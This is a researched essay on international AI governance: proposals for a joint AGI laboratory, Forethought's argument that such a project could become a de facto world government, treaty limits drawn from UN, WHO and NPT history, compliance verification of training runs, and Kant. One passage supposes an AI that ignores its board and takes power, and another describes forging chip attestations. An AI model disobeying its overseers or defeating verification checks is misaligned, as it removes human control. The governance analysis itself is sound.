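An authority that only restricts AI regulates chips and models that belong to others. If it built the most capable AI itself, it would own the chips and models involved, and it might not need borrowed troops or a remote off switch to enforce its decisions.

### CERN, the island and the "Demis plan"

People usually call such a body a "CERN for AI". CERN, the physics laboratory, lets its members share equipment that few of them could afford alone, and any country may still build its own accelerator. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who later chaired Britain's AI Safety Institute, proposed a stricter "island" model. As Wasil describes it, a joint international laboratory would study superintelligence in a highly secure facility, and governments would ban such research everywhere else. The ban would also require inspectors to look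 for secret projects.

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, also favoured a joint laboratory. He would have liked the best scientists to work together on the last stages of building human-level AI in "a kind of CERN-like effort", even if that took a decade or two longer (Financial Express, *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis wanted to keep AI in the lab longer*). By August 2026 he was promoting a body that would test models built by others and draft safety standards, and he compared its eventual international role to the IAEA's (Cyprus Mail, *From Famagusta roots to AI’s top table*, 2026).

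His older idea is still being discussed. In October 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees about three proposals for developing AI safely, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. He reportedly preferred the first, an inspectorate like the IAEA. Under the second, the "Demis plan", the leading companies would merge or channel their research through one consortium, which would supply models to participating countries. In the third, a company whose AI could improve itself would use its new economic power to "melt everyone else's GPUs", or deprive its rivals of AI chips. Altman called this one "terrible", according to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals*.

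The CERN label also covers milder ideas. In *A CERN for AI-assisted science?*, Koukoulopoulos (2026) uses it to call on scientists to organise a response to AI that can solve famous mathematical problems. IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026) reports that the United States and 16 other countries endorsed an initiative in October 2026 to speed up science with AI and widen researchers' access to computing. Sharing computers or using AI for science gives nobody control over the most capable system, so the argument that follows applies only to a project that builds that system.

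### How a laboratory could become a government

Forethought, a research group in Oxford, sets out the argument in Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The writer calls the note "more like work-in-progress" than Forethought's usual publications and does not currently plan to take the research further. It claims only that the first project to build AGI might become a de facto world government if progress is fast enough. Each step depends on a condition that could fail:

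| Step | Condition | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| The project's board decides what its AI obeys | Developers can make AI follow instructions reliably | The AI disobeys, or outsiders can veto its instructions |
| AGI soon leads to superintelligence | AI speeds up AI research greatly, and for long enough | Progress stays steady or runs into bottlenecks |
| The project gains a decisive strategic advantage | Rivals are too far behind to respond | Close rivals reach the same level soon afterwards |
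| Nobody stops the project | It can manage without outsiders | A government seizes it, suppliers cut it off or other states threaten war |

Forethought thinks the most obvious arrangement is for the board to have final authority over the AI's instructions, including any changes to them. If the AI then became superintelligent, the board might use it to build an army quickly, sabotage competing projects or disarm other countries without bloodshed. Forethought admits that this is speculative. It would be up to the board whether to give its power back, for example by publishing the model. If the first condition failed and the AI ignored the board, the world might still lose its freedom, but to the AI rather than to the authority.

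The second step requires an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI faster and faster. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that Hinton, Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic warned in September 2026 that automating AI research could start one. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, has since said that forthcoming models could automate such research, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. These are forecasts, though they come from people who know the technology well.

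Measured AI progress has been fast and steady. The best score on Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests of AI, has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. An intelligence explosion should make the score rise faster. The speed-up might appear first inside a company, where outsiders see little. In November 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to the website Globaia, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so the public has to rely heavily on METR's judgement.

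### How far behind are the rivals?

No developer has a long lead today. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier of the index since 2023 has come from the United States, but that Chinese models have trailed by only seven months on average (range 4 to 14). It separately estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have been about four months behind the best closed ones. American companies have also overtaken one another. Google took the record from OpenAI on 31 March 2025 and lost it 16 days later.

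These gaps compare released models, so a company could be further ahead with models it hasn't released. A lead of a given number of months also matters more when progress is faster. If AI research sped up tenfold, a seven-month lead would equal almost six years of progress at the present rate. The follower would also speed up, but only after reaching the same point, and by then the leader might have stopped it. Close competition therefore protects the world much better against a moderate acceleration than against a very large one.

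A joint project might also remove the competition. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes a project whose members would stop training frontier models of their own. The project would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would happen otherwise, to be "decisively ahead". The lead is meant to improve safety, since a developer that is far ahead can pause when something looks dangerous without being overtaken. But the same lead would help to satisfy the third condition for becoming a world government.

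### Who could stop it?

A private company would find it hardest to escape outside control, because its government has an army and can monitor the company, restrict its models (as the US government did with Anthropic's) or take it over. A government project has no such superior, so other countries would have to restrain it. They could threaten war or refuse to supply equipment until they got access to the model.

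Control over the supply of AI chips is a real source of leverage. Many steps in making them depend on only one to three companies, while each type of dual-use equipment that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024). The United States could not easily replace Dutch chip-making machines. However, a country that already had its chips could keep using them after a cut-off. If an intelligence explosion came mainly from better algorithms and took a few months, an embargo would probably come too late.

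An international project would weaken this check too. Forethought wants the founders to include the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany because the chip industry depends on them. It would leave Taiwan out of the founding group, despite its chip factories, because it hopes this would make China more likely to join. Forethought acknowledges that a coalition would have more military power and fewer potential enemies than one country, and could contain the whole supply chain. A multilateral project is therefore more likely than a national one to become a world government. Forethought still recommends a multilateral project because of who would control that government.

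### Why Forethought still prefers several governments

By default, a company's AI would obey its chief executive or board. Forethought points out that nobody designed corporate governance to restrain political power, and expects that a government would take over a successful company anyway, in haste and without allies. A project run by one government could become a dictatorship if that government did, but if several governments ran it, the others could resist.

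Forethought wants a coalition of democracies rather than all countries, partly because it thinks the United States would not give up enough power for a global democracy. It also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country. In the countries most likely to join the coalition, the figure was 31 per cent.

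Forethought also argues, less convincingly, that most of the gain in moral diversity comes from going from one ruler to 100 million represented people. That is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to all 8 billion adds only about one. But the second change still concerns more than 7 billion people, whom the project might govern without giving them a vote. Forethought proposes offering non-members a share of the benefits and promising to respect their sovereignty. Those promises would be hard to enforce against a superintelligent project.

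Forethought's support for the whole plan is tentative. It worries about bureaucracy, poor decisions and concentrated power, and it isn't confident that an international project would be better than well-regulated private development. It also thinks American leaders would be more likely to join if they expected an intelligence explosion, but that they probably won't.

### Are four governments safer than one?

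Forethought supports its case with what it calls a very simplified model. Suppose each democratic government has a 20 per cent chance of having a leader who would try to make the project autocratic. If *n* governments would have to act together to succeed, and their risks are independent, the chance of autocracy is 0.2ⁿ. For four governments it is

0.2⁴ = 0.0016, or 0.16 per cent.

This reasoning depends largely on each government's risk of becoming authoritarian being independent of the others', but a war or a financial crash could push several democracies towards authoritarian rule at once. The project would add another danger, because all four governments would rely on the same AI, and someone who secretly changed its instructions might gain influence over all of them.

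Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance of a common shock that turns all four governments. To keep each government's total risk at 20 per cent, its risk without the shock, *q*, must satisfy

0.05 + 0.95*q* = 0.20, so *q* ≈ 0.158.

The chance that all four turn autocratic is then

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.158⁴ ≈ 0.051, or about 5.1 per cent.

The second figure is this reference's arithmetic, not Forethought's, and the 5 per cent is only an illustration. With the shock, the joint risk is about 32 times as high as in the independent case. Adding more governments would hardly reduce it, because the joint risk cannot fall below the risk of the shock itself. But 5.1 per cent is about a quarter of the risk with one government, so there is still a case for sharing control, though a weaker one.

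The value of *n* is also doubtful. Under Forethought's plan, the United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes, and a simple majority would settle most questions. The United States could decide those questions alone, so *n* is one and the risk is back to 20 per cent. Major decisions, such as limits on the AI's instructions, would need two-thirds of the votes. The plan's summary also requires two-thirds of the founding members to agree, but the attached draft treaty omits this condition.

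That omission could give the United States control of the project. Companies could buy shares in the project but could not vote. If they bought all of the 23 per cent on offer to new investors, and the project counted only voting shares, the United States would have at least 52 votes out of 77, or 67.5 per cent. It could then make every major decision alone, including amending the treaty.

Forethought adds physical safeguards for this reason. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have kill switches for the data centres. If the technology allows, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model, and two-thirds of them would have to agree to unlock it, which means six governments with nine founders. These safeguards would do more than the voting rules to make *n* larger than one, as long as no government found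 a way around them.

### Power without a new mandate

An authority that builds advanced AI itself could become a world state without the usual signs of mandate drift. Its AI could go from doing office work to outclassing every army without its staff seeking new tasks or its members granting any.

The project's founding text might permit it to act against rivals. One of the aims in Forethought's plan is "preventing destructive or destabilising applications of AI technology", and a board could argue that this covered a rival's AI project or a foreign army that used AI. The project would also set the training threshold above which other developers needed its approval, initially 10²⁷ FLOP, and would decide which non-members were in good enough standing to trade in AI products. It would therefore regulate its competitors while being the leading developer. Belfield's design avoids this by giving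 inspection to an international agency and development to a separate partnership between the United States and its allies.

The 1946 atomic authority would also have owned the industry it governed, but AI that could do nearly all human work could run courts and collect taxes, which uranium cannot do. The authority could also raise revenue without taxes by selling the AI's work, and it could build its own force from robots or automated weapons. Members might keep a legal right to leave but have no practical way to use it. A narrow treaty would offer little protection against this, because the authority's power would come from its chips and models. *Il CERN dell'intelligenza artificiale non è un centro di ricerca* (Kettmaier, 2026) makes a similar point about a European CERN for AI, describing its infrastructure as a constitution that determines who owns and who governs.

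## Which limits keep an authority narrow?

A treaty is more likely to restrain an authority that only inspects or restricts other people's AI than one that builds its own AI. Governments have already applied most of the available limits to other organisations, with mixed results.

### A list of powers

A treaty can list what an authority may do and forbid everything else. But no list covers every situation, and international judges fill the gaps with the doctrine of implied powers, which lets an organisation do some things its treaty doesn't mention.

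The leading case followed the assassination of Folke Bernadotte, the UN mediator in Palestine, in September 1948. The General Assembly asked whether the UN could claim compensation from a state responsible for harming UN staff, including compensation for the victims. The Charter did not mention such claims. The International Court of Justice's *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949) held that the UN could make them. The judges reasoned that the UN must send people to dangerous places, and that its staff can work independently only if they can rely on the UN's protection instead of their own government's. The UN therefore has any power "essential to the performance of its duties". In the text that the United Nations (1949) circulated to its members, the judges denied that this made the UN a state, still less "a super-State".

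The American judge, Green Hackworth, disagreed and found no implied power to make claims for staff (Hackworth, 1949, *Dissenting Opinion by Judge Hackworth*). *The doctrine of implied powers of international organizations* quotes his narrower rule that an implied power must be necessary for using a power the treaty expressly grants. Suppose a treaty gives an AI authority the duty to prevent superintelligence and the power to inspect data centres. Under Hackworth's rule, inspectors could probably bring their own measuring equipment. Under the majority's rule, the authority could also argue that it must question scientists, since it cannot do its duty without knowing what they are working on.

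In 1962 the International Court of Justice interpreted the UN's powers even more broadly. The Soviet Union and France were refusing to pay for peacekeeping operations that they considered illegal. In *Certain Expenses of the United Nations*, the court found by nine votes to five that the costs of the UN forces in the Congo and the Middle East were expenses of the organisation, which its members had to share. The court presumed that an action is lawful if it appropriately serves one of the UN's stated purposes. It observed that the UN has no procedure for testing whether its own acts are valid, so each UN body must decide, at least at first, how far its powers extend. This gives each body a provisional version of the final say that states have. But the court also stressed that the forces operated with the consent of the countries concerned, and that only the Security Council could order coercion.

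The International Court of Justice took a much stricter view of the World Health Organization (WHO). In 1993 the WHO's members voted to ask the Court whether using nuclear weapons in war would be illegal, given the effects on health and the environment. In *Legality of the Use by a State of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), the Court refused to answer, by 11 votes to 3. It held that the WHO could prepare for the medical effects of a nuclear war, but that those effects would be the same whether or not the war was legal. The WHO's constitution allows "all necessary action" to attain its objective, but this did not change the result. Under what the judges called the principle of speciality, an organisation lacks the general powers of a state and has only those that serve the purposes its members gave it. They added that the idea of a specialised agency would mean almost nothing if such an agency could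 rule on any weapon that affected its work.

These opinions are compatible, since implied powers depend on an organisation's purposes and the UN's are far broader than the WHO's. They suggest that an AI treaty's statement of purpose would restrain the authority more than its list of powers. The purpose "verify that members observe the training limit" would imply few powers beyond inspection, whereas "protect humanity from dangerous AI" could justify almost anything. The 1996 opinion also relied on the fact that other parts of the UN already dealt with weapons. An AI authority outside the UN system might have no other agencies whose responsibilities limited its own.

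### Who can take the authority to court?

The International Court of Justice was able to rule against the WHO because the WHO had asked it for an advisory opinion. An organisation that wants to expand its powers will seldom ask a court whether it may. When the OPCW's members voted in 2018 to let its staff name the users of chemical weapons, Russia could not take the dispute to the Court on its own. Only the OPCW's conference or its Executive Council can request an advisory opinion, with the General Assembly's authorisation, so the majority would have had to support a review of its own decision. Russia might have had an arguable case, because the Court held in 1996 that a majority vote cannot make an act lawful if it exceeds the organisation's powers, and that a contested resolution does not show that members have agreed on a new reading of their treaty.

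The EU has stronger review, because any member can sue and the rulings are binding. In 2000, after a challenge by Germany, the EU's Court of Justice annulled a ban on nearly all tobacco advertising. The EU had relied on its power to remove barriers to trade, and the judges found that this did not give it a general power to regulate the market. The EU passed a narrower ban three years later, which survived another German challenge. Such annulments are rare, which could mean that the EU mostly respects its limits or that its judges are lenient.

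The main drawback of court review for an AI authority would be delay. A government could sue to stop an inspection and move its chips while the judges deliberated. The treaty could let inspections go ahead during a case, but then the court could only rule after the inspectors had seen everything.

### Money, vetoes and amendments

The 1962 opinion supported the UN's view of its powers, but the Soviet Union and France still refused to pay, and the UN could not collect the money. Under the Charter, a member two years behind on its contributions loses its vote in the General Assembly, but few governments wanted to risk driving a great power out of the UN. The Assembly avoided contested votes for nearly all of its 1964 session, and in August 1965 the United States stopped insisting on the penalty.

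Control of the budget is therefore a strong but crude limit, even if the law favours the organisation. After the United States announced that it was leaving, the WHO said in November 2025 that it would lose nearly a quarter of its staff by the middle of 2026. A similar cut at an AI authority would remove inspectors as well as officials looking for new tasks, and a government with something to hide could cut funding to get rid of the inspectors.

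Whether a veto keeps an organisation narrow depends on what happens if members do nothing. The UN's sanctions on Iraq, imposed in 1990, had no end date, and the United States and Britain could veto any resolution to lift them. The main sanctions stayed in place until 2003, although France and Russia wanted to relax them. By contrast, the panel of experts that monitored sanctions on North Korea needed a new mandate every year. In March 2024 Russia, which was receiving North Korean weapons, ended the panel's work with a veto. A veto restrains an organisation best when the organisation's powers lapse unless members renew them, but this also lets a violator's ally end inspections.

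Strict amendment rules help keep a treaty's text unchanged. Nobody has amended the NPT, and the few amendments to the UN Charter mainly enlarged two of its councils. But members that cannot change a text tend to reinterpret it, which is how the UN came to run peacekeeping forces that its Charter never mentions. Members of a rigid AI treaty would have more reason to do this, because its technical definitions could be out of date within a year. MIRI's draft treaty makes the limits easy to revise but the purposes hard to amend. There is little agreement on the best rule. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review that covers 49 proposals for new bodies, leaves open how an institution should update its mandate.

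### Expiry dates and Intelsat

Governments that do not yet trust an organisation can agree to it for a limited time. In August 1964 a group of mostly Western countries set up Intelsat, which ran the first worldwide system of communications satellites. The United States was far ahead in the technology, and the American company Comsat managed the system and held 61 per cent of the votes. European governments accepted this only as an interim arrangement. The agreement required the partners to report by the start of 1969 on what should replace it.

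The replacement took longer than planned. Negotiations opened in Washington in 1969, and the permanent agreements came into force in February 1973. They capped any member's share of the votes on the governing board at 40 per cent and phased out Comsat's management role over six years. The interim agreement had no fixed expiry date and stayed in force until its successor was ready, so satellite service continued during the negotiations. The United States gave up its majority but stayed in the organisation, partly because it wanted a worldwide network and needed other countries to connect to it. A government that thought it was close to superintelligence might see less need for partners.

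Expiry dates have a poor record of ending organisations. The UN refugee agency and FATF both began with fixed terms and became permanent. The NPT had an initial term of 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. The coal and steel treaty expired on schedule, but by then the EU had taken over its work. A deadline seems more useful for redistributing power inside an organisation, as happened in Intelsat, than for abolishing it. A deadline can also weaken restraint, because a country that expects a training limit to end in five years has reason to stockpile chips in the fourth year.

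### The right to leave

The NPT lets a member withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea gave notice in March 1993, after the IAEA had asked to inspect two suspected waste sites, but suspended the withdrawal in June, one day before it would have taken effect. North Korea expelled the inspectors at the end of 2002, and on 10 January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the next day, arguing that only one day of the old notice remained. Other members have never agreed on whether this was valid. The Security Council took no action against the withdrawal, and North Korea tested its first nuclear bomb in October 2006.

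An authority whose members can leave lacks one of the five marks of statehood, and each member can resist a growing mandate by threatening to leave. But the member most likely to leave may be the one that most needs watching, and it can use its membership to acquire equipment and knowledge before it goes.

Negotiators can make leaving slower or harder. The Security Council affirmed in 2009 that a state remains responsible for NPT breaches it committed before withdrawing. The two MIRI texts preserve a right to leave in little more than name, because members surrender their clusters and would still face the threat of attack after leaving. A middle course would require a departing member to return whatever it had received through the treaty and accept inspections during a long notice period, but let it keep hardware it had built itself. The United States and China would still pose a real risk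 under this arrangement because they can build their own hardware. Their threats to leave would also be the most credible, so a right to leave protects weaker members mainly if they leave as a group.

### Checking compliance without seeing the data

An authority cannot misuse data it never receives. Nuclear experts developed this idea for inspecting warheads, because no country will show a warhead's design to a foreign inspector. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on equipment that would measure the plutonium in a closed container and show only a green or red light. The prototypes worked, but the three parties never put the system into use.

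Yonadav Shavit, then a researcher at Harvard, proposed something comparable for AI training in a 2023 paper. In simplified form, it would work like this:

1. At regular intervals during training, the developer's chips record a hash of the model. A hash is a short code calculated from a file. Any change to the file changes the code, but the code does not reveal the file.
2. The developer keeps the model and its data, and declares how it trained the model.
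3. Inspectors choose some intervals at random, and the developer repeats that part of the training on computers that both sides trust.
4. Those computers report only whether the result matches the recorded hash and whether the training followed the rules.

Inspectors would not need to repeat much of the work. If a fraction *f* of the intervals is false and inspectors check *k* of them at random, the chance that they miss every false one is about

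(1 − *f*)ᵏ.

If 5 per cent of intervals are false and inspectors make 60 checks, the chance that they miss every false interval is 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046, so they would catch the developer about 95 per cent of the time. This covers only chips that inspectors know about, since a hidden data centre would supply no hashes.

Some of the tools needed for verification already exist. Inspectors could count the chips in a declared building, meter its electricity and interview its staff. Recent Nvidia chips can encrypt data while processing them and issue a signed statement of what software they are running. In December 2025, Reuters reported that Nvidia had built optional software to estimate which country a chip is in. Scher and colleagues consider verification practical today, but acknowledge that it could leak sensitive information and that new ways of developing AI could make the agreement they propose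 less effective.

The parts that would protect secrets from inspectors are less mature. In a 2025 study, Mauricio Baker and colleagues described six largely independent ways of verifying large-scale AI work, including security features inside chips, separate devices attached to them, and programmes for whistleblowers. They concluded that states could eventually verify compliance with rules on AI, but that nobody had yet built or stress-tested many of the technologies. In October 2025 another group showed why testing matters by extracting keys from supposedly secure processors with equipment that cost less than $1,000. They could then forge the signed statements on which Nvidia's protection relies. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which the inspected party would have under a treaty.

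Even with a perfect device, inspectors who see only a green light could not notice something nobody thought to ask about. Unrestricted searching, by contrast, exposed Iraq's secret enrichment programme in 1991. The device would also need protection from the authority itself, which could otherwise secretly update the software to collect other information or add an off switch.

### One authority or several?

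Governments could instead divide the work so that no organisation held much power. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick expect AI governance to become a "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions with none in charge. Climate policy already works like this, with separate bodies for treaties, scientific assessment and finance. Klein and Patrick distinguish four functions for AI governance: building scientific understanding, setting standards, sharing benefits and keeping the peace. The institutions for each function could have different members, so China and the United States might both join a scientific panel without agreeing on military rules.

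In *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, Nabil also prefers several bodies. He argues that autonomous weapons, facial recognition and access to AI in poor countries have little in common as policy problems, so the UN should give them to its existing agencies instead of creating one agency without a specific mandate. His argument is convincing against an authority for AI in general, but weaker against an inspectorate for the largest training runs, which would have a specific mandate that no existing agency covers.

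The Carnegie Endowment paper acknowledges that a regime complex can leave gaps, duplicate work and let governments choose whichever forum suits them. In a 2020 paper, Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp weighed whether to centralise AI governance. They listed efficiency and political power as advantages of a central body. The disadvantages they listed were slowness, brittleness and the difficulty of attracting many members to strict rules. They thought a well-designed central body covering a coherent set of issues could be beneficial, but that locking in a bad one could be worse than fragmentation.

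The political power they list as an advantage is what critics of a world state fear. But dividing an authority restrains it only if the parts can refuse one another. If the same two governments dominated the agency that counted chips, the council that ruled on breaches and the body that controlled exports, they could act almost as if they ran a single organisation. Dividing the functions works better when different countries control them, for example if Dutch and Japanese suppliers of chip-making equipment had to agree before a cut-off.

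### A citizens' assembly as witness

All these limits rely on governments and officials to watch one another. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, propose a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of governments and AI companies.

The essay treats the AI race as a stag hunt, a game in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them cooperate, while any of them can catch a hare alone. Suppose that a shared slowdown is worth 10 to each of two countries, racing is worth 6 whatever the other does, and slowing down alone is worth nothing. If *p* is the chance that the other country slows down, slowing down is the better choice when

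10*p* > 6, or *p* > 0.6.

The two countries can cooperate without a world government forcing them to, as long as each is confident enough that the other will cooperate. Landemore argues that this confidence requires verification and a witness whom all sides believe. The independent evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit would not be enough, because the companies would hire them and set the thresholds they apply, which would do little to reassure a rival government.

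The argument fails if racing against a country that has slowed down is worth more than 10, because then each country would rather race even if it fully trusted the other to slow down. President Trump's claim that the winner of the race wins everything implies payoffs of this kind.

Experience suggests that citizens' assemblies can deliberate well but have little power over governments. In 2019 and 2020 a French convention of 150 people chosen by lot made 149 proposals on climate policy, and the government weakened or dropped many of them. The Global Assembly of 2021 brought together 100 people from around the world and presented a declaration at that year's UN climate conference, but no government had to act on it. An assembly might usefully decide whether an AI authority's temporary powers should continue. Letting an assembly grant new powers would be risky, because officials could then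 claim a mandate from humanity that overrode governments' objections.

### Which limits would an emergency weaken?

The limits that rest on members' own resources have the best evidence behind them. This ranking is a judgement, since nobody has tested the limits against one another:

| Limit, strongest evidence first | Record | Likely effect of an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Members keep the money and the force | Has restrained the UN, the IAEA and the OPCW for decades | Members may lend both freely |
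| Right to leave | Real, but North Korea used it to build a bomb | Others may threaten any country that leaves |
| Vetoes and hard amendment rules | Block new treaty text, less often new interpretations | Vetoes fail if the great powers agree |
| Narrow purpose with court review | Worked against the WHO and the EU, but not the UN in 1962 | Judges may rule too late |
| Expiry dates | Changed control of Intelsat, seldom end an organisation | Frightened members are likely to renew |
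| Several separate bodies | Common, but little evidence that it prevents growth | Governments may merge them for speed |
| Verification that hides data | Prototypes and partial tools | Governments may demand full access |
| Citizens' assembly | No test with real power over an international body | Officials may bypass it |

Court review would probably fail first, because courts are slow. The International Court of Justice spent about four months on its 1949 opinion, seven on its 1962 opinion and nearly three years on the WHO's question. The 30-day emergency changes that the MIRI texts allow could end long before such a court ruled on them.

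Vetoes could stop limiting an authority almost as quickly. On 28 September 2001, 17 days after the attacks on New York and Washington, the Security Council unanimously ordered every country to criminalise the financing of terrorism and freeze terrorists' assets. The Council had usually dealt with particular conflicts, but this resolution in effect made law for the whole world. None of the five permanent members objected, so the veto did not protect other countries. The resolution had no end date and remains in force 25 years later. The Council still had to rely on national governments to pass the laws, search the banks and make the arrests.

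## Would Kant's objection apply to an AI authority?

If the great powers can agree to set aside an authority's limits in an emergency, smaller countries have good reason to ask what kind of ruler they might get. Kant thought a world state would become despotic, but he never fully explained why. His readers have proposed different explanations, which lead to different conclusions about whether his objection applies to an AI authority.

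### What was Kant warning about?

Kleingeld's 2004 article *Approaching Perpetual Peace* argues that Kant objected to forcing states into a union but still hoped they would freely join a world federation with coercive powers. If states could force one another into a union, the strongest would set the terms and might abolish a better constitution than its own. Kleingeld doesn't think this risk was Kant's main reason, because it would not rule out just states conquering unjust ones, which he also opposed. She thinks his main reason was that a state is a union of people under laws they give themselves, and compulsion takes that choice away from them, even if it is meant to help them.

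Her evidence includes Kant's remark that states have "outgrown" the right of others to force a wider constitution on them. He also describes universal monarchy as the result of one power outgrowing the others and absorbing them. And he did not criticise the American states for giving up their external sovereignty, though one would expect him to if he opposed every such transfer.

However, Kant blames despotism on size, and a voluntary union of the whole world would be as large as a conquered one. Fang adds that Kant thought states had usually begun in violence and still expected them to improve, so a violent origin cannot be what makes a state despotic.

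In *Kant and the Law of War* (2021), Arthur Ripstein reads Kant's warning about "soulless despotism" as a rejection of colonialism, according to Fang. Kant did condemn European conquests in America, the Spice Islands and India, and he gave foreigners only a right to visit. In the *Metaphysics of Morals*, he also denied that a conqueror may make a defeated state a colony. Sánchez Madrid (2018) examines the legal arguments behind this position in *Kant's Criticism of European Colonialism*. On Ripstein's reading, the danger is presumably that one people will rule another, whether or not the empire covers the whole world.

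However, the passage about soulless despotism is about neighbouring states merging and does not mention colonies. Kant also first warned of a despotic world state in 1793, when he may still have supported colonial rule, so Ripstein's explanation suits the 1795 text better than the earlier one. In a separate essay on Kant and colonialism, Kleingeld finds that he defended colonial rule during the 1780s and early 1790s. In lectures that he probably gave in 1782, he said that India would be happier under stronger European control.

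Fang thinks size really is the problem, because it weakens public debate. Kant called free speech "the sole palladium of the people's rights". People who argue in public about laws that affect them learn to judge those laws and can press their ruler to reform. They do this partly for honour and partly out of self-interest. In a world state, most decisions would be so remote and abstract that people would stop paying attention, and a ruler could safely ignore the few intellectuals who still objected.

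A world state would also have no rivals. In a 1786 essay, Kant wrote that only the danger of war still moderated despotism, because a state needs wealth to be strong and people produce wealth only if they have some freedom. Fang concludes that even a republican world state that everyone had joined voluntarily would be undesirable.

Only this one of the three explanations shows how size could lead to despotism, but Fang has to assemble it from scattered texts. Kant does not mention public debate when he warns about a world state. Fang also cites a review of research on municipalities, which found that people participate less in larger communities, but this is weak evidence about a whole planet. India has about 1.4 billion people, far more than any state Kant knew, and roughly two-thirds of its voters turn out for national elections.

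### Four possible authorities

The table applies each explanation to four kinds of AI authority, from the weakest to the strongest.

| What the authority does | If Kant feared forced union | If he feared colonial rule | If he feared distance from citizens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets standards | No objection: states may ignore it | Objection only if a few countries write the rules for the rest | Little objection: national parliaments still decide |
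| Inspects | No objection if members agreed freely | Objection if some countries inspect and others only submit | Slight objection: the public sees few of the findings |
| Compels | Objection if it compels countries that never joined | Objection if outsiders control it | Partial objection: it is remote, but covers one field |
| Owns the strongest AI | Objection unless every country joined freely | Objection on behalf of countries without a vote | Strong objection |

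None of the explanations gives much reason to oppose a body that only sets standards. The main concern is who writes the standards. Coeckelbergh warns that global AI governance could become an unjust and hegemonic regime if it left out the Global South. Most countries already have no seat on FATF.

An inspectorate is also acceptable on most versions of the objection if the inspections are mutual. If American and Chinese inspectors visited data centres in each other's countries, neither country would be ruling the other. The NPT is harder to defend because it exempts five nuclear powers. The other members consented to this, so the objection to it is stronger on Ripstein's reading of Kant than on Kleingeld's.

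Whether Kant's objection applies depends most on when the authority can compel countries. Thomas Carson, a philosopher whom Kleingeld criticises, argued in 1988 that the great powers could agree on a world state and then force the other countries to join. Kleingeld thinks this process is obviously despotic. The proposals in the two MIRI texts are milder, since they would force outsiders to give up only one kind of project, but on her reading Kant would still object because those countries never accepted the ban. He would not object on these grounds to penalties for members that had joined freely.

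If Fang is right, consent is not enough. An authority that governed only AI training would be much less dangerous than a world state, because its members would keep their own newspapers, parliaments and rivals. But its rules would attract little public attention. Few voters would notice if a council lowered a training limit from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP, even though the change could determine which companies and universities may do research.

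Kant's objection would be most serious, on all three explanations, for an authority that owned the strongest AI. It could overpower countries that had not joined and govern them without giving them a vote. It would also undermine Kant's reason for thinking that rulers must leave people some freedom, because if AI could do nearly all work, a ruler could become rich without free citizens. A national government with such an AI could do the same, even if it still had rivals.

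### Would compulsion in one field be despotism?

An authority that can compel its members differs from the league Kant proposed, however narrow its mandate. It would be despotic in his technical sense only if the same power made and executed its laws.

By this test, one part of MIRI's draft treaty is despotic on a small scale. The Director-General, whose staff carry out the rules, could also make emergency changes to them. The drafters could fix this by giving a separate body the power to make emergency changes.

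Separating the powers would not be enough to make an authority fully republican. Fang distinguishes two levels of despotism in Kant. At the first, there are no settled public laws, because whoever enforces a law can change it at will. At the second, the laws are public and settled, but they serve a private interest and not everyone could rationally agree to them. The proposed US-Chinese coalition could separate its powers properly and still be despotic at the second level if, for example, it wrote limits that protected the American and Chinese lead over everyone else.

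Kant scholars disagree about whether departing from his league matters in itself. *In Defence of Kant's League of States* (2010) argues that a voluntary league is right in principle and not a temporary substitute for a world state. If so, Kant would reject compulsion even in a single field. If Kleingeld is right, Kant would see a freely accepted power to compel as a step towards his ideal, though probably a premature one. He wanted states to become republics and agree on basic principles first, and she notes that he once expected the whole process to take thousands of years. Supporters of an AI authority want it within a few years, and want its members to include China and other countries that are not republics in his sense.

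The case for not waiting goes back to Friedrich Gentz, a Prussian writer who complained in 1800 that states would honour a free treaty only until one of them was willing and able to break it. Kleingeld replies that a permanent league can mediate disputes that would otherwise lead to war, and that critics count its failures and overlook the wars it prevented. This reply is a good defence of a forum where governments can discuss an AI incident. It is less convincing if one secret training run could give a country a decisive strategic advantage, because mediation would then begin too late.

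### Can limited powers escape the objection?

Several philosophers have looked for something stronger than Kant's league and weaker than a world state. Jürgen Habermas argued in 1995 for turning the UN into a cosmopolitan democracy with coercive powers, but later decided that humanity lacked the shared identity that a federal world state would need. He instead proposed a multilevel "world domestic policy without a world government". A reformed UN would deal with peace and human rights, while large states and regional unions such as the EU would negotiate over the economy and the environment. Under this division, the UN could handle a ban on superintelligence, and the lower levels could handle rules on AI in banks or hospitals.

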